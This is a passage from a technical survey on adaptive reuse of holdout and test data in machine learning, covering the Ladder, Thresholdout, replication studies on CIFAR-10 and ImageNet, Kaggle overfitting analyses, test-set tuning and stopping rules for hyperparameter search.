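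With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the final published score is within about 16 points of the true score, using a step of about five points. With a million submissions, the margin is about 19 points. These margins are too wide to separate similar models, but they grow very slowly with the number of submissions.

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder without one. It publishes a new score only if the lead over the previous best exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the two models' losses. Suppose a new model corrects 30 of the previous best model's mistakes on 1,000 examples and makes 20 new ones. It leads by one point and needs a lead of more than 0.7 points, so the Ladder publishes its score. If it corrects 130 mistakes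 and makes 120 new ones, it still leads by one point but needs more than 1.6, so the Ladder doesn't publish its score.

This requirement corresponds to a lenient significance level of about 0.15, with no correction for repeated testing or adaptive reuse. Blum and Hardt call the test primarily heuristic. Even so, when they changed the majority-vote attack to combine only the random lists that had raised the published score, the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected for the best of that many random lists.

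They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used another 8,400. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, and the differences in score were too small to be statistically significant.

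Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is not much overfitting to prevent. It also can't show how entrants would have behaved with less feedback, because they had chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's more precise scores.

An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own published best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which avoids the problem.

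### What each method reveals

In this invented example, a developer submits six models, one after another. Thresholdout has a threshold of three points, a budget of two, and a little noise. The Ladder has a step of one point.

| Model | Training score | Holdout score | Thresholdout's answer | Budget left | Ladder's published best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 2 | 78% |
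| B | 79.0% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 2 | 78% |
| C | 84.5% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 1 | 79% |
| D | 81.2% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 1 | 79% |
| E | 88.0% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 0 | 79% |
| F | 82.0% | 81.3% | No answer | 0 | 81% |

Thresholdout shows that the training scores of C and E are inflated, but doing so uses up the budget before the developer submits F, the best model. Its answers can also be wrong by about as much as the threshold, so D looks 1.5 points better than C although their holdout scores differ by only 0.5.

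The Ladder reveals F's improvement but gives no sign that E was worse than C. It has a rule for accepting a new best model but no stopping rule, because it has no budget and never ends access. Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why ordinary reuse is sometimes harmless, since an analyst who only checks whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following it.

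### Fresh data or noisy answers

A simpler method is to divide the holdout set into portions and use each one once. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the cost of *k* rounds with error α and failure probability δ as

*k* ln(2*k*/δ) / (2α²)

examples. With 10,000 examples, an error of ten points and a 5% failure probability, this allows 28 rounds. Splitting also requires everyone to agree on the portions, which *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes can be difficult when several studies share a dataset.

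The error from noisy answers grows more slowly with the number of rounds than the error from splitting the data. But in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that their guarantees beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large. To test whether loose proofs explained this, they attacked a holdout set of 5,000 examples protected by normally distributed noise. Even with 50,000 questions, the error they caused was within a factor of 2.5 of the guaranteed limit, so better proofs could not lower that limit much. For Thresholdout, the gap between the error and the limit was much wider and grew with the number of questions, so either its guarantee is very pessimistic or stronger attacks exist.

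The Guess and Check method allows for worst-case overfitting only if it occurs. It splits the data into a guess set and a holdout set. Any procedure may use the guess set to propose an answer with a margin of error, which the method then tests on the holdout set. Suppose the proposal is 80% plus or minus five points, and the holdout average has its own margin of two points. The method accepts the proposal if the holdout average is between 77% and 83%. Otherwise, it returns a rounded holdout average and makes its later checks stricter. It stops answering when the holdout set can no longer support the requested margin.

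In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, Guess and Check answered roughly 100 times as many questions as the best guarantee for noise alone allowed, and it beat data splitting with as few as 2,000 examples. With at least 8,000 examples, using Thresholdout to make the guesses increased the number of questions answered nearly 100-fold again. However, the simulated analyst asked a difficult adaptive question only when the question's number was a perfect square, about 200 times in 40,000, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each method for this sequence. A developer who adapts after every trial might fail more checks and benefit less.

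### Test data for updated medical classifiers

Medical device makers have a strong reason to reuse test data, because patient records with reliable diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) simulated repeatedly updating a classifier and testing it on the same data. This led to overfitting even when developers received only one overall score each time. Thresholdout substantially reduced the overfitting but made the reported scores somewhat less certain. Gossmann and colleagues also extended some of Thresholdout's guarantees to AUC, a common measure in medical imaging, although Rogers and colleagues point out that these guarantees need unrealistically large datasets.

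Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues continued this work in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (2021). They modified and retrained five kinds of learning algorithm over several rounds, testing every version on the same small dataset. With ordinary reuse, the measured AUC rose well above the true AUC. Thresholdout reduced this bias, but again made each score more uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration summarises these results on its web page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*.

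Thresholdout works less well with a small test set. If a model is truly 80% accurate, its score on 200 patients has a standard error of 2.8 points. Even if the developer's own estimate is correct, the test score will differ from it by more than four points about one time in six. With a four-point threshold, each of these chance differences would use up a unit of budget even without overfitting, and the noise Thresholdout adds would make the scores still less precise.

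For small samples, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) replaces noisy scores with a series of hypothesis tests. Each test assumes that a proposed modification is unacceptable and approves it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. The procedures divide the permitted chance of error among the modifications the developer might propose, and account for the fact that similar models tend to get similar results.

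### Pass/fail tests in software development

Software teams often use *continuous integration*, in which a program tests every change to the shared code and reports whether it passed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for models. A team specifies a condition, such as "the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one", along with an error tolerance, a reliability level and a maximum number of tests. The program calculates how many labelled examples this requires. After the team has used all its tests, the program prompts the team for a new test set, and developers may then use the old one as a validation set.

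The team can send the results to someone outside the development group or tell developers each time whether their model passed. Telling developers requires more labels because they can use the results to adjust later models. These are the numbers for 32 tests with 99.99% reliability.

| What the team tests | Error tolerance | Labels if developers see no results | Labels if developers see pass or fail |
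|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy exceeds a fixed level | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Accuracy exceeds a fixed level | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| New model beats the old one | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| New model beats the old one | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Showing developers the results requires only about 2.5 times as many labels as hiding them, because there are few tests and each reveals one bit. For 1,000 tests, the same formula gives a factor of about 44, so this approach suits daily releases better than automated tuning. A third option is to tell developers about every failure but replace the test set after the first passing result. Each test set then needs no more labels than if the results were hidden, because it is reused only while every test on it has failed, which leaves only one possible history.

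Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users considered it reasonable to label 30,000 to 60,000 examples for 32 tests, which two to four engineers could do in a day. To get closer to that range when testing for small improvements, the program uses the similarity between successive models. If a new model changes at most 10% of the old one's predictions, 32 adaptive tests with a one-point tolerance need about 67,000 examples. People have to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, or about 2,200 per test.

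They tried the program on eight successive models that a team had entered in a 2019 contest to recognise emotions in text. The standard formula required 44,268 labels to detect two-point improvements, but with these reductions the contest's 5,509 test examples were enough. Under all three conditions they tried, the program kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, in line with the models' test accuracies. The developers had not seen any of these results while building the models, so this trial did not test protection against adaptive reuse.

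### Obstacles to adoption

All these methods require someone to keep the holdout set from the developers. A competition host does this by withholding the labels, but someone tuning a model alone has the files and can calculate an exact score at any time. Renggli and colleagues distinguish the team that supplies the test data from the team that builds the models, but acknowledge that the two teams may be the same people. Medical regulation comes closer to enforcing a separation. The consultancy Innolitics quotes FDA guidance that device makers may need a "firewall" to keep algorithm developers from learning anything about the test data.

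Developers also lose precision they need for tuning. Late in a search, many gains are smaller than a point, so a threshold or step of several points would hide them. The formal guarantees do little to make up for this loss, and Rogers and colleagues call the guarantees' failure to beat simple baselines a major obstacle to practical adoption.

It is unclear how many teams used such methods in 2025 and 2026. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of practitioners' views, quotes one who thought best practices were less well defined for machine learning than for other software. The study recommends logging performance metrics for every code change. If a team logged exact scores from one fixed holdout set, its developers would get the detailed feedback that ease.ml/ci withholds. The FDA page, written after March 2023, presents Thresholdout as research and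 says that device makers still need safe ways to reuse test data. More recently, a version of the Ladder that reveals only one bit per attempt has been used to decide which changes by AI agents to accept.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives simpler advice. It tells readers to use a real test set as rarely as possible and to be more careful when the stakes are high and the dataset is small. This leaves each developer to decide how many uses are too many.

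## 2018 to 2026: reused test sets mostly preserve model rankings

By 2018, image-recognition researchers had been comparing models on the same two public test sets for almost a decade, without the Ladder or any similar protection. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten classes. The ImageNet set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. It is officially a validation set, but most papers used it both to tune their models and to report results. If this reuse had done as much harm as the worst-case theorems allow, much of the field's apparent progress would not have been real. Researchers checked by collecting new images and scoring the old models on them.

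### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. CIFAR-10's creators had paid students to pick clear pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues worked out which keywords the CIFAR-10 images came from and drew new images in nearly the same proportions. One of them selected candidates using the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They ran no classifier on the new images, about 2,000 in all, until the set was complete.

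All 30 models tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from about 93% to about 85% for two standard types of network, VGG and ResNet, and retuning their hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 percentage points. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from four points to eight.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr and tested more models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress. On each dataset, a straight line predicted a model's new accuracy from its old one. In percentage points, the lines were

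CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2.

A model that scored one point higher on the old images scored about 1.7 points higher on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher for ImageNet. If later models had improved mainly through tuning on the old test images, their gains would have been smaller on the new images.

### Why Recht and colleagues blame the data

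Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts. The first is the effect of reuse, the gap between a model's score on the old images and its true accuracy on the source they came from. The second is the change in true accuracy between the old source and the new one, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 new images, chance rarely moves a score by more than a point, so an 11-point drop must come almost entirely from reuse or harder images.

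To see how much the choice of images matters, they asked paid workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given class, as ImageNet's creators had done. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. On the set whose images were picked by an average of 73% of workers, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on the 85% set and 2.1 points higher on the 93% set, so filtering alone can shift accuracy by about 14 points. But filtering doesn't fully explain the drop in the main ImageNet results. Those results come from the 73% set, which by this measure should have been no harder than the original, whose images were picked by an average of 71% of workers.

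Older methods provide further evidence against reuse as the main cause. Random features and Fisher vectors, which preceded modern neural networks, lost about as much accuracy as the networks or more, even though researchers had tuned them far less on these images.

Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

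Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Making all the images harder by the same amount then lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for every classifier, which costs an accurate one fewer percentage points. The last column below applies this calculation to some of their results.

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop, in points | Drop in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
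|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

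On CIFAR-10, a single shift in difficulty accounts for all three drops. On ImageNet, the shift is slightly larger for the best models, which could mean that the new images vary more in difficulty or that the best models had overfitted the old images a little. If the shift had been the same for PNASNet as for Fisher vectors, PNASNet would have scored about 1.4 points higher on the new images, so any extra overfitting was probably small.

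The comparison can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require a second test set from exactly the same source.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle creates such a pair of test sets by dividing each competition's test examples into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores decide the final ranking. When the split is random, both parts come from the same source, so a consistent gap between public and private scores points to overfitting.

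Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, looking most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these 34, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across the full range of submissions. The average difference exceeded about two points in only five competitions, all of which had very small test sets or faulty splits.

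They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, these public scores were about one point too high. In a speech-recognition competition with 24,263 submissions, the private scores were slightly higher than the public ones. Selecting submissions by public score would make the public scores somewhat too high even without adaptive reuse.

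For a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a difference as large as the observed one. In most of the largest competitions, large differences were more common than chance would predict. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, as would be expected from reuse. But the calculation treats each submission as having its own random split, and with nearly 200,000 test examples it can detect tiny differences. The study therefore suggests that some overfitting occurred but usually amounted to less than one point.

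Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples as protection against adaptive overfitting. They did not analyse changes in rank, because many submissions have nearly equal scores and can swap places by chance. Kaggle entrants know that the private scores decide the winner, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting that a developer tuning alone may not have.

### Similar models share their luck

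One reason that reuse does so little harm is that models tend to fail on the same examples. Suppose *k* equally good models have scores with standard error *s*, and any two scores have correlation ρ. Model *i*'s score can then be written as

true accuracy + *s* × (√ρ *Z* + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ),

where *Z* is luck that all the models share, εᵢ is luck specific to model *i*, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The shared luck moves every score up or down together, so it has no effect on which model wins and averages out to zero. Picking the best score exploits only the specific luck, so the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For 100 models that are all 80% accurate, scored on 1,000 examples, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the expected excess from 3.2 points to 3.2 × √0.1, or about 1.0.

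In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet models by how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image. Pairs agreed in this sense on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

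High agreement doesn't necessarily mean high correlation, because accurate models agree on most examples anyway. For two models with the same accuracy *a* that agree on a share η of examples, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − (1 − η) / (2*a*(1 − *a*)).

At the ImageNet models' average accuracy of 75.6%, the correlation is about 0.6, which reduces the expected excess by about a third. In an automated search on CIFAR-10, models agreed on 97.5% of images, but they were 96.8% accurate, so their correlation was again about 0.6. Models that are 80% accurate would have to agree on 96.8% of examples to have a correlation of 0.9. These sets of models were not that strongly correlated, though close variants of one model may be.

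Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models chosen in advance, the union bound gives 257,397, and accounting for pairwise similarity gives about four times as many. If they assume that all the models are right on some of the images and make independent errors on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, because they also share errors on the harder images, but Mania and colleagues expect these shared errors to make overfitting even less likely.

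Similarity between models can also help when reuse is adaptive. If the models a developer might try fall into few enough groups of similar models, the error from exact scores can grow as slowly as *k*^(1/4)/√*n* for *k* models and *n* examples, the same rate as with the noisy answers of 2015. But this condition is hard to check because it covers every model the developer might have tried, including those that different scores would have led the developer to try.

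### Many classes make attacks harder

The majority-vote attack works well with two classes because flipping every label in a list that scores below 50% produces a list that scores above 50%. With 1,000 classes, a random list is right on only about 50 of 50,000 images, and a low score reveals little about the right labels. When the attacker combines many lists, the correct label also has to get more votes than each of the 999 wrong ones.

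In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved limits on what any attack can gain if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels. With *m* classes, *n* examples and *k* scores, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the gain is at most about

max( √(*k*/(*mn*)), *k*/*n* ).

The first term is larger until *k* reaches about *n*/*m*. For the first 1,000 scores on a ten-class test set of 10,000 images, the limit is therefore about a third of the two-class limit of √(*k*/*n*). Feldman and colleagues' efficient attack gains only about √(*k*/*n*)/*m*, so having many classes may reduce overfitting more than the proof guarantees.

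Real developers do know something about the labels, which removes part of the protection. In an experiment on ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues used an existing model to find the two most likely labels for each image, reducing the choice from 1,000 classes to two. Their best attack gained about three points from 5,000 scores. By the earlier formula, the majority-vote attack would gain about ten points with the same number of scores on a two-class test set of the same size. Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning developer is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

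### Limited memory and short descriptions

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and makes the best possible use of it. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) instead model an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each answer and determines the next question. They limit how strongly this knowledge can influence later questions. As the limit loosens, their guarantee moves from the one for questions fixed in advance to the one for fully adaptive questions.

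A simplified example shows why limited memory helps. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials, learns one bit from each, and bases each new model only on the trial number and the last ten answers. There are at most 1,000 × 2¹⁰ possible models, about a million, whereas a developer who remembers every answer could reach about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With 10,000 validation examples, limiting memory this way lowers the ceiling on the error from 18.7 points to 3.0. But a developer who keeps modifying the current best model carries earlier answers forward in its code, even after forgetting them. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) object that the idea of forgetful researchers seems impossible to test and doesn't help anyone avoid or detect overfitting.

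Arora and Zhang propose measuring how many bits it takes to describe the successful method, regardless of how its developers found it. There are at most 2^*b* descriptions of *b* bits. If one of them is enough to reproduce a model, the union bound over all of them limits the gap between the model's score on *n* test examples and its true performance to about √(*b*/*n*), times a small constant.

The description has to make sense to an imaginary expert who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing since. This expert would understand "train with a momentum of 0.9", because momentum training is older than ImageNet. But the description would have to explain batch normalisation, which researchers invented later and may have adopted partly because it did well on ImageNet. It can leave out the network's millions of weights, because the expert can train a new network from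 the instructions.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152 and estimated its length at 426 bits, assuming that the expert already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The model's top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among its five best guesses, was 4.49% on ImageNet's validation images. By their theorem, the true error is at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence. If the expert doesn't know AlexNet, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. Counting ten bits per English word, instead of one bit per character, raises the limit further to 9.49%.

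These limits are much tighter than the worst-case ones, but still too loose to confirm a ranking. DenseNet-264's measured error was only 0.8 points higher than ResNet-152's, but the smallest margin for ResNet-152 is 2.9 points. The method also depends on judgements about what the expert knew. Bertran and colleagues later tested the idea directly by asking new AI agents to rebuild models from very short prompts.

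### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Most textbooks forbid tuning on the test set, but it is common in practice. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, withholds its test labels, so the developers of models such as BERT and RoBERTa chose settings and reported results on the same development data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much difference this makes.

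They used eight models for each of five datasets and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each of the 40 model-dataset pairs.

1. Draw a training set at random with replacement from all the available examples, then divide the examples not drawn equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Train the model with 30 random configurations, including different random seeds.
3. Pick the configuration with the best validation score, and separately the one with the best test score.
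4. Compare the test scores of the two chosen models.

This required training 36,000 models. Because the validation and test sets are random halves of the same examples, the two selection rules yield equally good models on average. Any average difference in the selected models' test scores is therefore inflation from tuning on the test set.

The table shows the average inflation across the eight models for each dataset. For comparison, it gives the excess that the normal calculation predicts for the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors. The last two columns show how many of the eight models overtook a rival on average accuracy.

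| Dataset and task | Test examples | Average inflation, in points | Predicted excess, in points | Overtook a rival when only one side tuned on the test set | Overtook a rival when all did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D: recognising digit-like signals | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: recognising images | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE: judging whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 0 |
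| MRPC: detecting paraphrases | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA: judging whether sentences are grammatical | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 1 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of all 40 pairs. This was almost certain, because the configuration with the best test score can never score below the other one on that set. The inflation was between a quarter and a half of the predicted excess, as one would expect from candidates that make similar mistakes and differ in real quality. On CIFAR-10, both rules chose the same configuration in nearly half of the runs.

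In 35 of the 40 pairs, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's accuracy across runs. This is a lenient threshold, because each run used new training and test data, while competing models on a public benchmark share a test set. Inflation always raises the score of a developer who tunes on the test set, whereas run-to-run variation can raise or lower it.

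When every model was tuned on the test set, the average rankings barely changed. The best model stayed the same on all five datasets, and the only changes were two swaps, one on MRPC and one on CoLA, each between neighbouring models that were almost equally good. But when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. CIFAR-10 provides little evidence about rankings either way, because its eight models were too far apart for tuning to reorder them easily.

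Rankings were less stable in individual runs. Switching all eight models to test-set tuning reversed 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairwise rankings per run, depending on the dataset. Ordinary variation between runs was larger. Two runs that both used validation tuning disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%, so tuning on the test set had inflated the scores without making the chosen models noticeably better or worse. The experiment used random search with only 30 configurations, so it does not show whether a longer search would have led to a worse choice, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that adaptive methods might overfit more. They don't recommend tuning on the test set, but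 they think that researchers who do it should say so and that comparisons among models tuned this way can still be useful.

### Small test sets and unequal access

Scores on small test sets can mislead badly, as the five unusual Kaggle competitions show. One had 90 public test examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from seven people and so were far from independent. A third had 209 public and 209 private examples, according to Roelofs and colleagues. If a model is truly 80% accurate, the difference between two scores on 209 examples each has a standard error of about four percentage points. Similar models share most of this random error, so if the public examples happen to be easier, nearly all the submissions can look overfitted even if none are.

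Unequal access to the test data threatens rankings more directly. Fregonara and colleagues cite an example from drug research, *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting of the Top-Ranked ADMET Prediction Models in TDC Leaderboards* (Koleiev and colleagues, 2026). These leaderboards rank models that predict how the body absorbs and processes a drug and whether the drug is toxic. Koleiev and colleagues deliberately tuned a single model on the test data, and it reached the top ranks.

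Developers can also gain an advantage by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

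The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that it is not unfair for one developer to submit more models for testing than another. They also argued that votes cast after a model's release correct an inflated score. Those votes do gradually remove the effect of luck, but a developer who can choose among 27 versions is still more likely to find a good one than a rival who tests only one. That part of the advantage reflects real quality, so it misleads users only if they think the ranking compares the developers' methods rather than the released models.

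## 2015 to 2026: rules for ending a hyperparameter search

Even if a reused test set ranks finished models fairly well, a developer tuning one model still has to decide when to stop. Since 2015, researchers have proposed many stopping rules, mostly for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate model of the validation score to choose each trial. They use three reasons for stopping: the search is already close to the best validation score available, further trials are not worth the resources they use, or the remaining gain is too small to measure with a noisy validation score. Only rules based on the third reason account for how reliable the validation score is.

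### Waiting for progress to stall

The simplest rule ends the search when the best score has not improved for a set number of trials, such as 10, 30 or 50. It works with any search method, but a long run without a new best is weak evidence that no better configurations remain. A random search that finds a new best on trial 20, for example, has a 29% chance of going 50 more trials without another. In *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried many settings of this rule and found that the best one varied between tasks, search methods and even repeated runs of the same method.

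Other rules use the surrogate to predict whether further search will help. Lorenz and colleagues (2015), who used Bayesian optimisation to design brain-imaging experiments, proposed stopping when the probability of beating the best result so far falls below a threshold. This rule treats a gain of 0.01 points the same as an equally likely gain of five points. Nguyen and colleagues (2017) used expected improvement instead, which also accounts for the size of the gain, but the right threshold then depends on the scale of the score and on how well the surrogate fits.

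Expected improvement also shrinks very fast. If the surrogate predicts that a configuration is worse than the incumbent by six of its own standard deviations, the expected improvement is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ standard deviations. At eight, it is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, or two million times smaller. This may be why Makarova and colleagues had trouble finding a useful threshold. The published values stopped many of their searches too soon, so they tried much smaller ones. When they tuned random forests, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ reduced the time saved only from 89.6% to 89.3%. They did not allow stopping in the first 20 of 200 trials, so most searches probably ended soon after trial 20 even with the strictest threshold.

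### Stopping when noise outweighs the remaining gain

Makarova and colleagues wanted a threshold that came from the data. Their argument starts with a bound on how much true performance a developer loses by stopping. Let *e* be a configuration's true error and *v* its validation error, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any configuration in the search space. Let *a* be the incumbent, *b* the configuration with the lowest validation error in the whole space, and *c* the one with the lowest true error. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

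*e*(*a*) − *e*(*c*) = [*e*(*a*) − *v*(*a*)] + [*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*)] + [*v*(*b*) − *v*(*c*)] + [*v*(*c*) − *e*(*c*)].

The two brackets that compare a configuration's true and validation errors are each at most ε. The bracket *v*(*b*) − *v*(*c*) is at most zero, because no configuration has a lower validation error than *b*. What remains is *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*), the *validation regret* *r*, meaning how far the incumbent is from the best validation score available. Therefore

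*e*(*a*) − *e*(*c*) ≤ 2ε + *r*.

If ε is one percentage point, reducing the validation regret from five points to one lowers the largest possible loss from seven points to three. Removing the last point lowers it only to two, and further searching cannot reduce it below that. Makarova and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when *r* is about as small as ε. The bound limits only the largest possible loss, so it does not show that further trials would be useless or harmful.

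A developer knows neither *r* nor ε and has to estimate both. For each configuration, the surrogate gives a predicted validation error μ and a standard deviation σ. From these the program calculates a pessimistic estimate, μ + √β σ, and an optimistic one, μ − √β σ. The estimated regret is

*r̄* = (lowest pessimistic estimate among configurations tried) − (lowest optimistic estimate among all configurations).

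The multiplier √β grows slowly with the number of trials. With three hyperparameters and 50 trials, the theoretical formula gives 4.8 standard deviations. Makarova and colleagues follow a common practice of dividing β by five, which reduces the multiplier to 2.2. Searches then end sooner, but the formal guarantee no longer holds. They also fit the surrogate only to the better half of the trials. Fitting it to all of them gave poor estimates of the regret, while fitting it to the best fifth more often underestimated the regret, which would end searches too early.

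In place of ε, they use the standard deviation of the incumbent's cross-validation score. If *s* is the standard deviation of its scores across *k* folds, they estimate this as

√(1/*k* + 1/(*k* − 1)) × *s*.

With ten folds and a fold-to-fold standard deviation of two points, the result is √0.211 × 2, or about 0.92 points. Treating the folds as independent would give 0.63 points. The larger figure accounts for the overlap between their training sets. The search ends when the plausible remaining gain, *r̄*, falls below 0.92 points.

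For example, suppose √β is 2 and the incumbent has a predicted error of 20.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so its pessimistic estimate is 20.4%. The most promising untried configuration has a predicted error of 20.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its optimistic estimate is 19.3%. The estimated regret is the difference, 1.1 points, and the search continues. If trials of similar configurations then reduce the untried configuration's standard deviation to 0.3 points, its optimistic estimate rises to 19.9%. The lowest optimistic estimate is now the incumbent's, 19.6%, so the estimated regret falls to 0.8 points and the search ends.

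One standard deviation is a rough substitute for ε. It can be too small, because ε must cover the error of every configuration in the bound, and the largest error among many is bigger than a typical one. In the earlier example of 100 equally good models, the best score was about 2.5 standard errors too high. One standard deviation can also be too large, because configurations scored on the same folds share much of their error, and shared error does not affect the choice between them. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.92 points and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.41. The rule could then end a search while the validation data could still reveal a gain of 0.8 points.

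### How much the rule saves

Makarova and colleagues tested the rule by tuning random forests and XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, on 19 datasets of roughly 1,700 to 11,000 rows. Each full search ran for 200 trials, each scored by ten-fold cross-validation. For each rule, they compared the time used and the error on separate test data when the search stopped with the time and error after all 200 trials. The rises in test error are relative, so a 5% rise takes an error of 20% to 21%.

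| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Rise in test error, random forest | Rise in test error, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new best in 10 trials | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| No new best in 30 trials | 69% | 67% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| No new best in 50 trials | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Probability of improvement below 10⁻¹² | 89% | 74% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Expected improvement below 10⁻¹⁶ | 89% | 72% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
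| Estimated regret below the score's standard deviation | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
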